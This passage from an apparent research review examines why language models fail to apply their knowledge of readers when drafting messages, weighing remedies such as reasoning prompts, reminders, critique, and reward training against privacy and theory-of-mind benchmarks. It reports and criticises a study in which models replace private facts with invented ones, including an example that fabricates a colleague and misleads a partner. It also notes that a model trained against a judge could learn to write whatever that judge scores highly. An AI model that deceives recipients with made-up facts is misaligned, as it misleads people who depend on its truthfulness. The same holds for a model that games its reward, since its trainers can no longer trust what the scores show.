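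Evidence from outside social matters also suggests that models fail to act on information they contain. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) found that a model's activations often indicated whether it needed a tool, but its behaviour didn't match. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) found a similar mismatch in medical cases written by physicians. A probe on Qwen 2.5 7B gave a randomly chosen hazardous case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one 98.2% of the time, but the model's written responses detected only 45.1% of the hazards.

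The paper subtracts one figure from the other and reports a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its behavior. But the two figures measure different things. The first measures how well the model ranks cases, while the second depends on how strong the evidence must be before the model mentions a hazard. A model could rank every case perfectly and still say nothing about most of them because its threshold for mentioning a hazard is too high.

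*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* describes an experiment in which a model answered "yes" to every question and so scored exactly 50%. But the model leaned towards "yes" more strongly when "yes" was right, and moving the cut-off between the two answers raised its accuracy to 81% without any probe. The model's output contained the information, but a strong bias towards "yes" hid it.

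Something similar could happen in an email. The model's representation of Dana's likely reaction might make the clause about a clear picture slightly less probable, but not enough to keep it out of the draft. Researchers could test for this by training a probe to recognise messages that slight their readers, then applying it at each token of a draft, especially just before "so that". They would also have to alter the representation and see whether the clause goes away, because the probe alone would show only that the information was there.

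The table lists observations that would help separate the five explanations. The first row can't show whether the request never brings Dana up or the task outweighs her reaction, because a reminder could both bring her up and give her reaction more weight.

| Observation | Explanations it supports | Explanations it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| A reminder about Dana that adds no facts removes the slight | The request didn't bring her up, or the task outweighed her reaction | Missing context |
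| The model's reasoning mentions that Dana may be hurt, but the slight stays | The task outweighed her reaction, or the model couldn't apply the point when composing | The request didn't bring her up |
| The slight disappears when the manager says that no reason is needed | The task outweighed her reaction | Missing context |
| Describing a different reader changes the answers but hardly changes the drafts, and the same model's drafts varied more before post-training | A default manner | Missing context |
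| Asked only which of two finished emails to send, the model picks the one without the slight, though it writes the one with it | Judging and composing differ | A default manner that affects every choice |
| The gap closes once the request contains every fact in the question | Missing context | The other four |
| Activations carry Dana's likely reaction just before the model writes the slight | The task outweighed her reaction, or the model couldn't apply the point when composing | The request didn't bring her up |

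## What makes a draft take its implications into account?

A model that can say how Dana will read the email already has the information it needs about her. It has to use that information while it writes, or to check the draft before the email goes out. Researchers have tried remedies ranging from one line of advice to retraining the model. Remedies that tell the model more about what to look for generally work better, but they leave less for it to identify by itself. Most of the evidence comes from privacy tests and multiple-choice questions, and very little comes from tactless emails.

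### Asking the model to consider the reader

The manager could add a line to her request, such as "Please consider how Dana will feel." General advice like this has had little effect in experiments. It barely changed models' answers on SimpleToM, and on PrivacyLens an instruction to protect privacy lowered GPT-4's leakage rate by less than two percentage points.

Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in a larger test, *PrivacyFlow*. Their agents worked through 986 sequences of about six tasks each, using email, a calendar and notes. For every sensitive fact, the researchers listed who was allowed to know it, and the agent could complete every task without telling anyone else. Six models avoided leaks in 68.1% to 89.5% of the tasks. A plain instruction about privacy changed those rates by at most 3.2 percentage points and made some models slightly worse.

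Users may not notice the leaks that remain. In a pilot study, Staab and colleagues counted 87 privacy failures in 240 tasks, and in 67 of the 87 the agent had also done what the user asked. One agent sent out a family reunion itinerary that also revealed people's health needs and a separation, which a user who checked only that the itinerary had gone out would have missed.

General advice may fail because a model can apply it to the wrong part of a draft. The email to Dana already thanks her for all her work. A model that tries to be more considerate could thank her more warmly and leave the clause about a clear picture unchanged.

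### Reasoning before writing

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they reply, which would be a natural time to think about Dana. *Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) and *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Inan and colleagues, 2025) both ran the PrivacyLens tasks on versions of the same models with and without this reasoning. Both also tried prompts that told the models what to reason about. The table shows the leakage rates.

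| Model and prompt | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, baseline | 30.4% | 32.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, directed reasoning | 23.1% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, baseline | 37.52% | 36.11% |
| Qwen3-14B, directed reasoning | 15.91% | 11.76% |
| Qwen3-8B, baseline | 39.76% | 43.17% |
| Qwen3-8B, directed reasoning | 24.20% | 22.39% |

With the baseline prompts, models that reasoned leaked about as often as models that didn't, although the baseline prompt for the Qwen models already included a general instruction about privacy. When the prompt included instructions on what to reason about, the reasoning versions did better in all three comparisons. Reasoning seems to help models take a consideration into account once someone has raised it, but doesn't reliably lead them to think of it on their own.

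Wang and colleagues had a model write down its thoughts before acting. They then read the thoughts that preceded leaks, which rarely mentioned privacy, even though the prompt did. The thoughts were mostly about finishing the task, as in "All information is relevant, I'm gonna draft an email now." When asked directly, the same model had classified the information as sensitive 98.0% of the time. Because the model wrote these thoughts on request, they aren't quite the same as the reasoning that a model produces by default. Wang and colleagues also examined only the cases that leaked, so their analysis can't show how often a thought about privacy prevented a leak.

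No study appears to have checked whether current models mention the reader in their reasoning about an ordinary email when nobody has brought the reader up. The models in the table date from 2025. Newer models still leak information on difficult tests such as AgentCIScope, but a leakage rate doesn't show whether a model considered the recipient and shared the information anyway.

The directed prompts were fairly detailed. Lan and colleagues had models go through each piece of personal information and explain whether sharing it was necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate. Wang and colleagues' prompt, PrivacyChecker, has the model list every flow of information in the task, using the five parameters of contextual integrity. The model then answers yes or no to each flow, with a short reason, and writes a message that leaves out the flows it rejected.

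PrivacyChecker cut GPT-4o's leakage rate from 33.06% to 8.32% and DeepSeek-R1's from 36.08% to 7.30%. On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 3, GPT-4o's average fell from 2.69 to 2.45 and DeepSeek-R1's from 2.58 to 2.35. Wang and colleagues consider this loss minimal, but a small drop in the average could come from large drops in some messages. GPT-4o's average would fall by 0.24 if about one message in eight fell from 3 to 1 and the rest didn't change. Lan and colleagues' prompt also made three of the four commercial models they tested less helpful. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost the most, falling from 2.75 to 2.31.

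Models leak less when they write their judgements down. When Wang and colleagues had the models judge each flow without stating the result, leakage rose from 8.32% to 11.36% for GPT-4o and from 15.91% to 30.63% for Qwen3-14B without reasoning. This makes sense, because only a written judgement becomes part of the text the model continues from.

Even when a model writes down its judgement, its draft doesn't always follow it. DeepSeek-R1 still leaked information in 36 of the 493 cases, which Wang and colleagues reviewed by hand. In 18, the model had wrongly decided that sharing was fine, which is ignorance. In 11, it had correctly decided against sharing but shared the information anyway. In three, it had missed the flow altogether, and the last four came from problems such as unstable scoring. The 11 cases are unusually direct evidence of a gap between knowing and doing, because the model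 had already written the right answer before it wrote the message.

A checklist of this type works better for preventing leaks than for preventing the slight in Dana's email. A leaked fact is in the material before the model starts writing, so the model can find it and leave it out. The slight to Dana comes from a reason that the model made up as it wrote. A list of everything in the manager's request would include Tom, the report, the board and Thursday, but not that reason.

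### Reminding the model what someone knows

A reminder goes further by stating the belief that matters. Saxena and colleagues used reminders and several other remedies to compare two explanations for the gap between explicit and applied theory of mind. Their capacity-limitation hypothesis is that models lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a belief to a prediction. Their latent-competence hypothesis is that models have the relevant social knowledge but don't consistently apply it.

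They tested three fairly small models on SimpleToM, the stories about people like Mary and her mouldy crisps. As in the original study, the reminder was the model's own answer to the question about what the person knows. In another condition, they gave the model a worked example, an answered question about behaviour from a different story of the same type. They also tried test-time training, in which they briefly trained a small set of added weights on that example and reset them after the model answered the new question.

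The table shows accuracy on the questions of what the person will do and whether that was reasonable. Guessing would score 50%.

| Added | Llama-3.1-8B, behaviour | Llama-3.1-8B, judgement | Qwen-2.5-7B, behaviour | Qwen-2.5-7B, judgement | GPT-oss-20B, behaviour | GPT-oss-20B, judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.9% | 26.2% | 50.7% | 74.0% | 69.6% | 3.1% |
| "Think step by step" | 32.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% | 74.4% | 71.8% | 8.0% |
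| Worked example | 66.0% | 14.0% | 60.5% | 45.4% | 73.4% | 26.8% |
| Test-time training | 37.1% | 26.4% | 55.0% | 74.5% | 71.4% | 5.3% |
| Reminder | 63.2% | 34.0% | 62.0% | 85.4% | 74.8% | 17.6% |
| Reminder and training | 69.7% | 33.7% | 66.4% | 86.4% | 77.3% | 18.7% |

Llama's answers about what the person knew were correct in 99.4% of the stories, but its predictions of the person's behaviour were less accurate than a coin toss. The reminder alone raised its accuracy on behaviour by 34.3 percentage points, and training added another 6.5. As with GPT-4o in the original study, the reminder added no new facts, so the improvement from the reminder is evidence of latent competence.

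The results for judgement are much less encouraging. Llama's accuracy stayed well below chance with every remedy. The worked example lowered it from 26.2% to 14.0%, and lowered Qwen's from 74.0% to 45.4%. This may be because the example always concerned behaviour, so it could show what people tend to do in such a story without showing how to assess it. But that wouldn't explain why GPT-oss improved. A remedy that improves one use of a belief can worsen another, and an overall score would hide this.

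Saxena and colleagues caution that a worked example may improve results by supplying something the model lacked, and that a failure to improve may only mean they tried the wrong remedy. They also tested models on DynToM, in which a character's beliefs and feelings change over five scenes. When they gave the models a table with the correct mental states for each scene, Llama's accuracy rose only from 19.7% to 22.0% and Qwen's from 35.7% to 42.2%. So these models often couldn't reason about how mental states changed even when they had an accurate record of them. That fits a lack of capacity, although a better prompt might have helped.

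The models have between 7 and 20 billion parameters, and Saxena and colleagues leave open whether larger ones would behave the same way. All the answers were also multiple choice, and picking "she pays for the crisps" from two options is very different from writing to Mary.

A bigger problem for anyone writing emails is that whoever writes the reminder must already know which implication the draft might overlook. The researchers knew that Mary's awareness of the mould was what mattered, so they asked only about that. A manager who knew that Dana might read the clause as a comparison could delete it without using a reminder. Reminders are therefore more useful for showing that a model neglected an implication than for preventing the neglect.

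A more practical version has the model identify the relevant beliefs itself. Saxena and colleagues tested a method in which the model first lists what each character can observe and infer, then answers the question with those notes in the prompt. On OpenToM, a test based on stories with several characters, Llama's accuracy rose from 42.5% to 48.1% and Qwen's from 40.5% to 45.6%, but GPT-oss's fell slightly. These gains are far smaller than the reminder's effect on SimpleToM, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

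### Predicting what the reader will infer

The model can try out a message on a simulated reader instead of waiting for a reminder. In the Wavelength experiments, choosing clues this way cut people's average error by nearly a quarter. For Dana, the model might write several versions of the email, predict her reaction to each and send the one it expects her to take best.

Staab and colleagues built something similar for privacy, a system called PrivacyFlow. Before it sends a message, it traces where each piece of information came from and why the user has it. It also estimates what the recipient already knows and simulates what they could infer from the message. It then sends a reduced version, blocks the message or asks the user what to do.

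The simulation is meant to catch messages that leave out the sensitive fact but let the recipient deduce it. For example, John's report to his manager mentions a lunch with a recruiter. A filter that searches for the words "job search" would let the report through.

With PrivacyFlow, the share of task sequences completed without any detected violation rose by 22 to 55 percentage points, depending on the model. The plain instruction's gain of 3.2 points isn't directly comparable, because it is for single tasks and one leak makes a whole sequence fail. But if the instruction had raised the best model's success rate on every task from 89.5% to 92.7%, the chance of no leak over six independent tasks would have risen from about 51% to 63%. That 12-point gain is still well below PrivacyFlow's smallest improvement.

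PrivacyFlow combines so many steps that we can't tell how much of the improvement came from simulating the recipient. When the system is allowed to ask the user about uncertain cases, it completes more of the tasks it is authorised to do, but the user has to make more of the decisions. In Dana's case, asking the manager would be worth the extra effort, because the model can't otherwise give an honest reason for choosing Tom.

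A simulated Dana may also differ from the real one. Wavelength players understood some clues less well than the model expected, and if a model misjudges Dana when asked about her, it will misjudge her in a simulation too.

### Criticising the draft and revising it

Critique and revision tells the model more again, because the model has a finished text and a specific complaint about it. Suppose the manager asks in a new conversation how Dana will read the email, and the model answers that the clause "so that the board gets a clear picture" implies that Dana would have presented the report less clearly. The manager then asks for a revision that fixes this. A good one would be:

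> Hi Dana, Tom will present your quarterly report to the board on Thursday. Thank you for all your work on it.

The original email mentioned the board only in the offending clause, so the revision had to mention it elsewhere for Dana to know where Tom was presenting. The model should also tell the manager, outside the email, that Dana may want to know why Tom is presenting, and offer to add the reason if there is one.

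A worse revision responds to the same critique like this:

> Hi Dana, I'm so sorry, and I really hope this doesn't come across the wrong way, but Tom will present your quarterly report to the board on Thursday. This is absolutely no reflection on your presentation skills, which are excellent. I completely understand if you're disappointed, and I'm so grateful for all your work.

This version removes the explicit comparison but still implies it by denying it. Nobody had mentioned Dana's presentation skills, so she will wonder why her manager defended them. The apology makes a routine decision sound like bad news, and the praise may not be true. By Grice's reasoning, Dana will look for an explanation for all this extra material, and the obvious one is that something is wrong.

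The wording of the critique probably affects how the model revises. The natural response to "Dana may feel slighted" is to add reassurance, whereas "This clause compares Dana with Tom" identifies the words that cause the trouble, so the natural response is to remove them. It also helps to limit the rounds of critique, because a model asked repeatedly for problems will keep finding them and may add another sentence of reassurance each time.

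The closest experimental evidence for this remedy is again about privacy. In AgentPrivArena, a second model that checked outgoing messages cut leakage by more than half with almost no loss of helpfulness. But removing a fact is simpler than fixing a message's tone, and a reviser can easily make a message too tactful. In the workplace game described earlier, Claude's rewrites of people's emails passed nearly every time, while the emails it wrote itself were even more tactful and mostly failed.

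Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested revision in a setting where a model had to learn a group's unwritten rules. A small Gemma model, the newcomer, discussed difficult exam questions with two other models that shared a hidden rule, such as including a certain symbol or writing "brimble" instead of "because". If the newcomer broke the rule, the others replied only "No response", so it lost the benefit of their reasoning.

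A newcomer given only a record of earlier discussions hardly ever learned the rule, even with Claude Sonnet. Wynn and colleagues therefore added an editing step. In the infer-and-edit version, a model reads the group's messages, writes down the rule it infers, and revises the newcomer's draft to follow it. This made the newcomer much better at following the rules and therefore at answering the questions, although the results varied widely with the type of rule and the model.

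However, the editing models also copied group members' personal habits, which nobody enforced, along with the real rule. In one case the only rule was to include a particular symbol, but the model described it as also requiring a second symbol, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". Wynn and colleagues then limited replies to 200 words and gave group members long-winded habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering, so that copying the habits would leave less room for the answer. Most combinations of model and editing method got worse at both the questions and the rule. For the strongest editing model, Gemma 4 31B, both measures fell by more than half.

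These results don't measure how a reader feels about a message, and the rules were deliberately arbitrary. But they suggest that a model taught to write to Dana using the manager's old emails might pick up the manager's habit of explaining every decision as readily as anything Dana appreciates.

### Leaving something out, blurring it or replacing it

A critique identifies what to leave out of a message, but not what to put in its place. *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares three options. Suppose an employee needs time off for a job interview. Her message to her manager could give no reason, a vague but true one, or a false one, such as a training session.

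Seven models wrote messages for 792 scenarios under each approach, and also with no attempt to hide anything. Another model played the recipient and asked two natural follow-up questions. A further model then read the conversation and tried to guess the private facts. Xiao and colleagues combined privacy and usefulness in one score:

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{leakage})\times\text{usefulness}$$

Leakage is 1 if the guess is exactly right, 0.5 if only the general category is right, and 0 otherwise. Usefulness depends on whether the message achieved its goal and satisfied the recipient.

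| Approach | Combined score | Sounds natural (1 to 5) | Rise in exact guesses after the follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide nothing | 0.694 | 4.40 | 6.2 points |
| Leave the fact out | 0.730 | 3.64 | 8.3 points |
| Make it vaguer | 0.664 | 3.41 | 11.8 points |
| Replace it | 0.764 | 4.35 | 3.9 points |

Vague messages did worst. They sounded evasive while still hinting at the truth, and the follow-up questions then drew out much of the rest. Replacing the fact scored highest, mainly because it kept 98.5% of the usefulness of an open message, compared with 86.6% for leaving the fact out. But leaving the fact out leaked the least for all seven models, even after the follow-up questions.

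The high score for replacement doesn't reflect its main drawback, that the recipient believes something false. A recipient who is happy with a lie counts as fully satisfied in the usefulness rating. Xiao and colleagues defend replacement as a way for users to manage what others learn about them. They limit it to facts about the user and exclude cases where the recipient needs the truth, such as medical care. They argue that the manager needs to arrange cover but doesn't need to know where the employee is going.

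One of their own examples goes beyond that limit. Someone asks their partner about James Peterson, a colleague disciplined for sharing confidential details. The model replies that the partner has mixed up the names, and invents a Michael Torres who left a memo in a printer tray. The invented story isn't a fact about the user, and it tells the partner that a correct memory is wrong. The reply received full marks for usefulness and sounding natural.

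In Dana's case, replacing the reason would mean inventing a kinder one for choosing Tom. She has a real interest in knowing why she isn't presenting her own report, and one conversation with Tom could reveal that the reason was made up. Leaving the reason out is better, though Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that she may then ask about it. That seems acceptable, since she will be asking the one person who can answer.

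### Training the model

All of these remedies depend on someone adding a prompt or an extra step. Training could in principle make considerate drafts the default. Lan and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. GPT-4 generated about 700 scenarios, each with facts that the message needed and facts that it shouldn't reveal. A correctly formatted response received this reward:

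$$R=\frac{\text{required facts included}}{\text{all required facts}}-\frac{\text{forbidden facts included}}{\text{all forbidden facts}}$$

A message with all three required facts and one of two forbidden facts would score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A message that revealed nothing would score 0, so the model couldn't score well by withholding everything.

The improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, which has longer and different tasks. Qwen2.5-7B leaked in 50.3% of cases at first, 44.8% with the directed reasoning prompt and 33.7% after training. Its helpfulness rose slightly, from 1.99 to 2.13 with the prompt and 2.08 after training. Lan and colleagues could also shift the balance between privacy and helpfulness. When they gave the required facts a quarter of the weight of the forbidden ones, leakage fell a little further to 32.3% and helpfulness fell to 2.01. When they reversed the weights, leakage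 was 38.5% and helpfulness was 2.12.

This method would be hard to apply to Dana's email because its reward relies on a keyword search. A program can search a message for a diagnosis or a bank balance, but it can't find a slight that way, since "clear picture" is harmless in most emails and the model could imply the same thing in countless other words. A reward for tact would need a judge that can recognize implications, and the model would learn to write whatever that judge scores highly, including apologies if the judge favors them.

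Another possibility is to train the model to interpret messages better, in the hope that it will also write better. In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare what a speaker said with what the speaker would probably have said if they had meant something else. Dana reasons the same way when she notices that a manager who only wanted to pass on the news would have stopped at "Thursday".

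The models generated their own practice questions, discarded the weaker half, and learned from reasoning that led to answers they judged correct. Average accuracy on three tests of interpretation rose by 5.37 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 5.50 for Qwen3-14B, bringing the larger model close to the available estimates for people. Scores in mathematics and general knowledge barely changed. Training without the comparison between alternatives helped less.

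All of Park and colleagues' pragmatic tests have the model interpret somebody else's words, so they don't show that the training improves drafting. If a model became better at identifying slights but kept writing them, its measured neglect would rise, because it could now identify slights in its drafts that it previously couldn't. Li and colleagues' earlier experiment gives some reason for optimism, since training on consistent pairs of answers and judgements improved both. But Li and colleagues trained the model to produce answers as well as judge them, whereas Park and colleagues trained only interpretation.

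On one test, their training reduced the cases in which the model missed what a speaker was implying from 40 to 22, but it didn't reduce inferences that went beyond the evidence. These remaining errors also matter for drafting, because a model that readily finds hidden criticism in other people's messages might also find it in its own harmless drafts and add needless assurances, such as telling Dana that nobody doubts her presentation skills.
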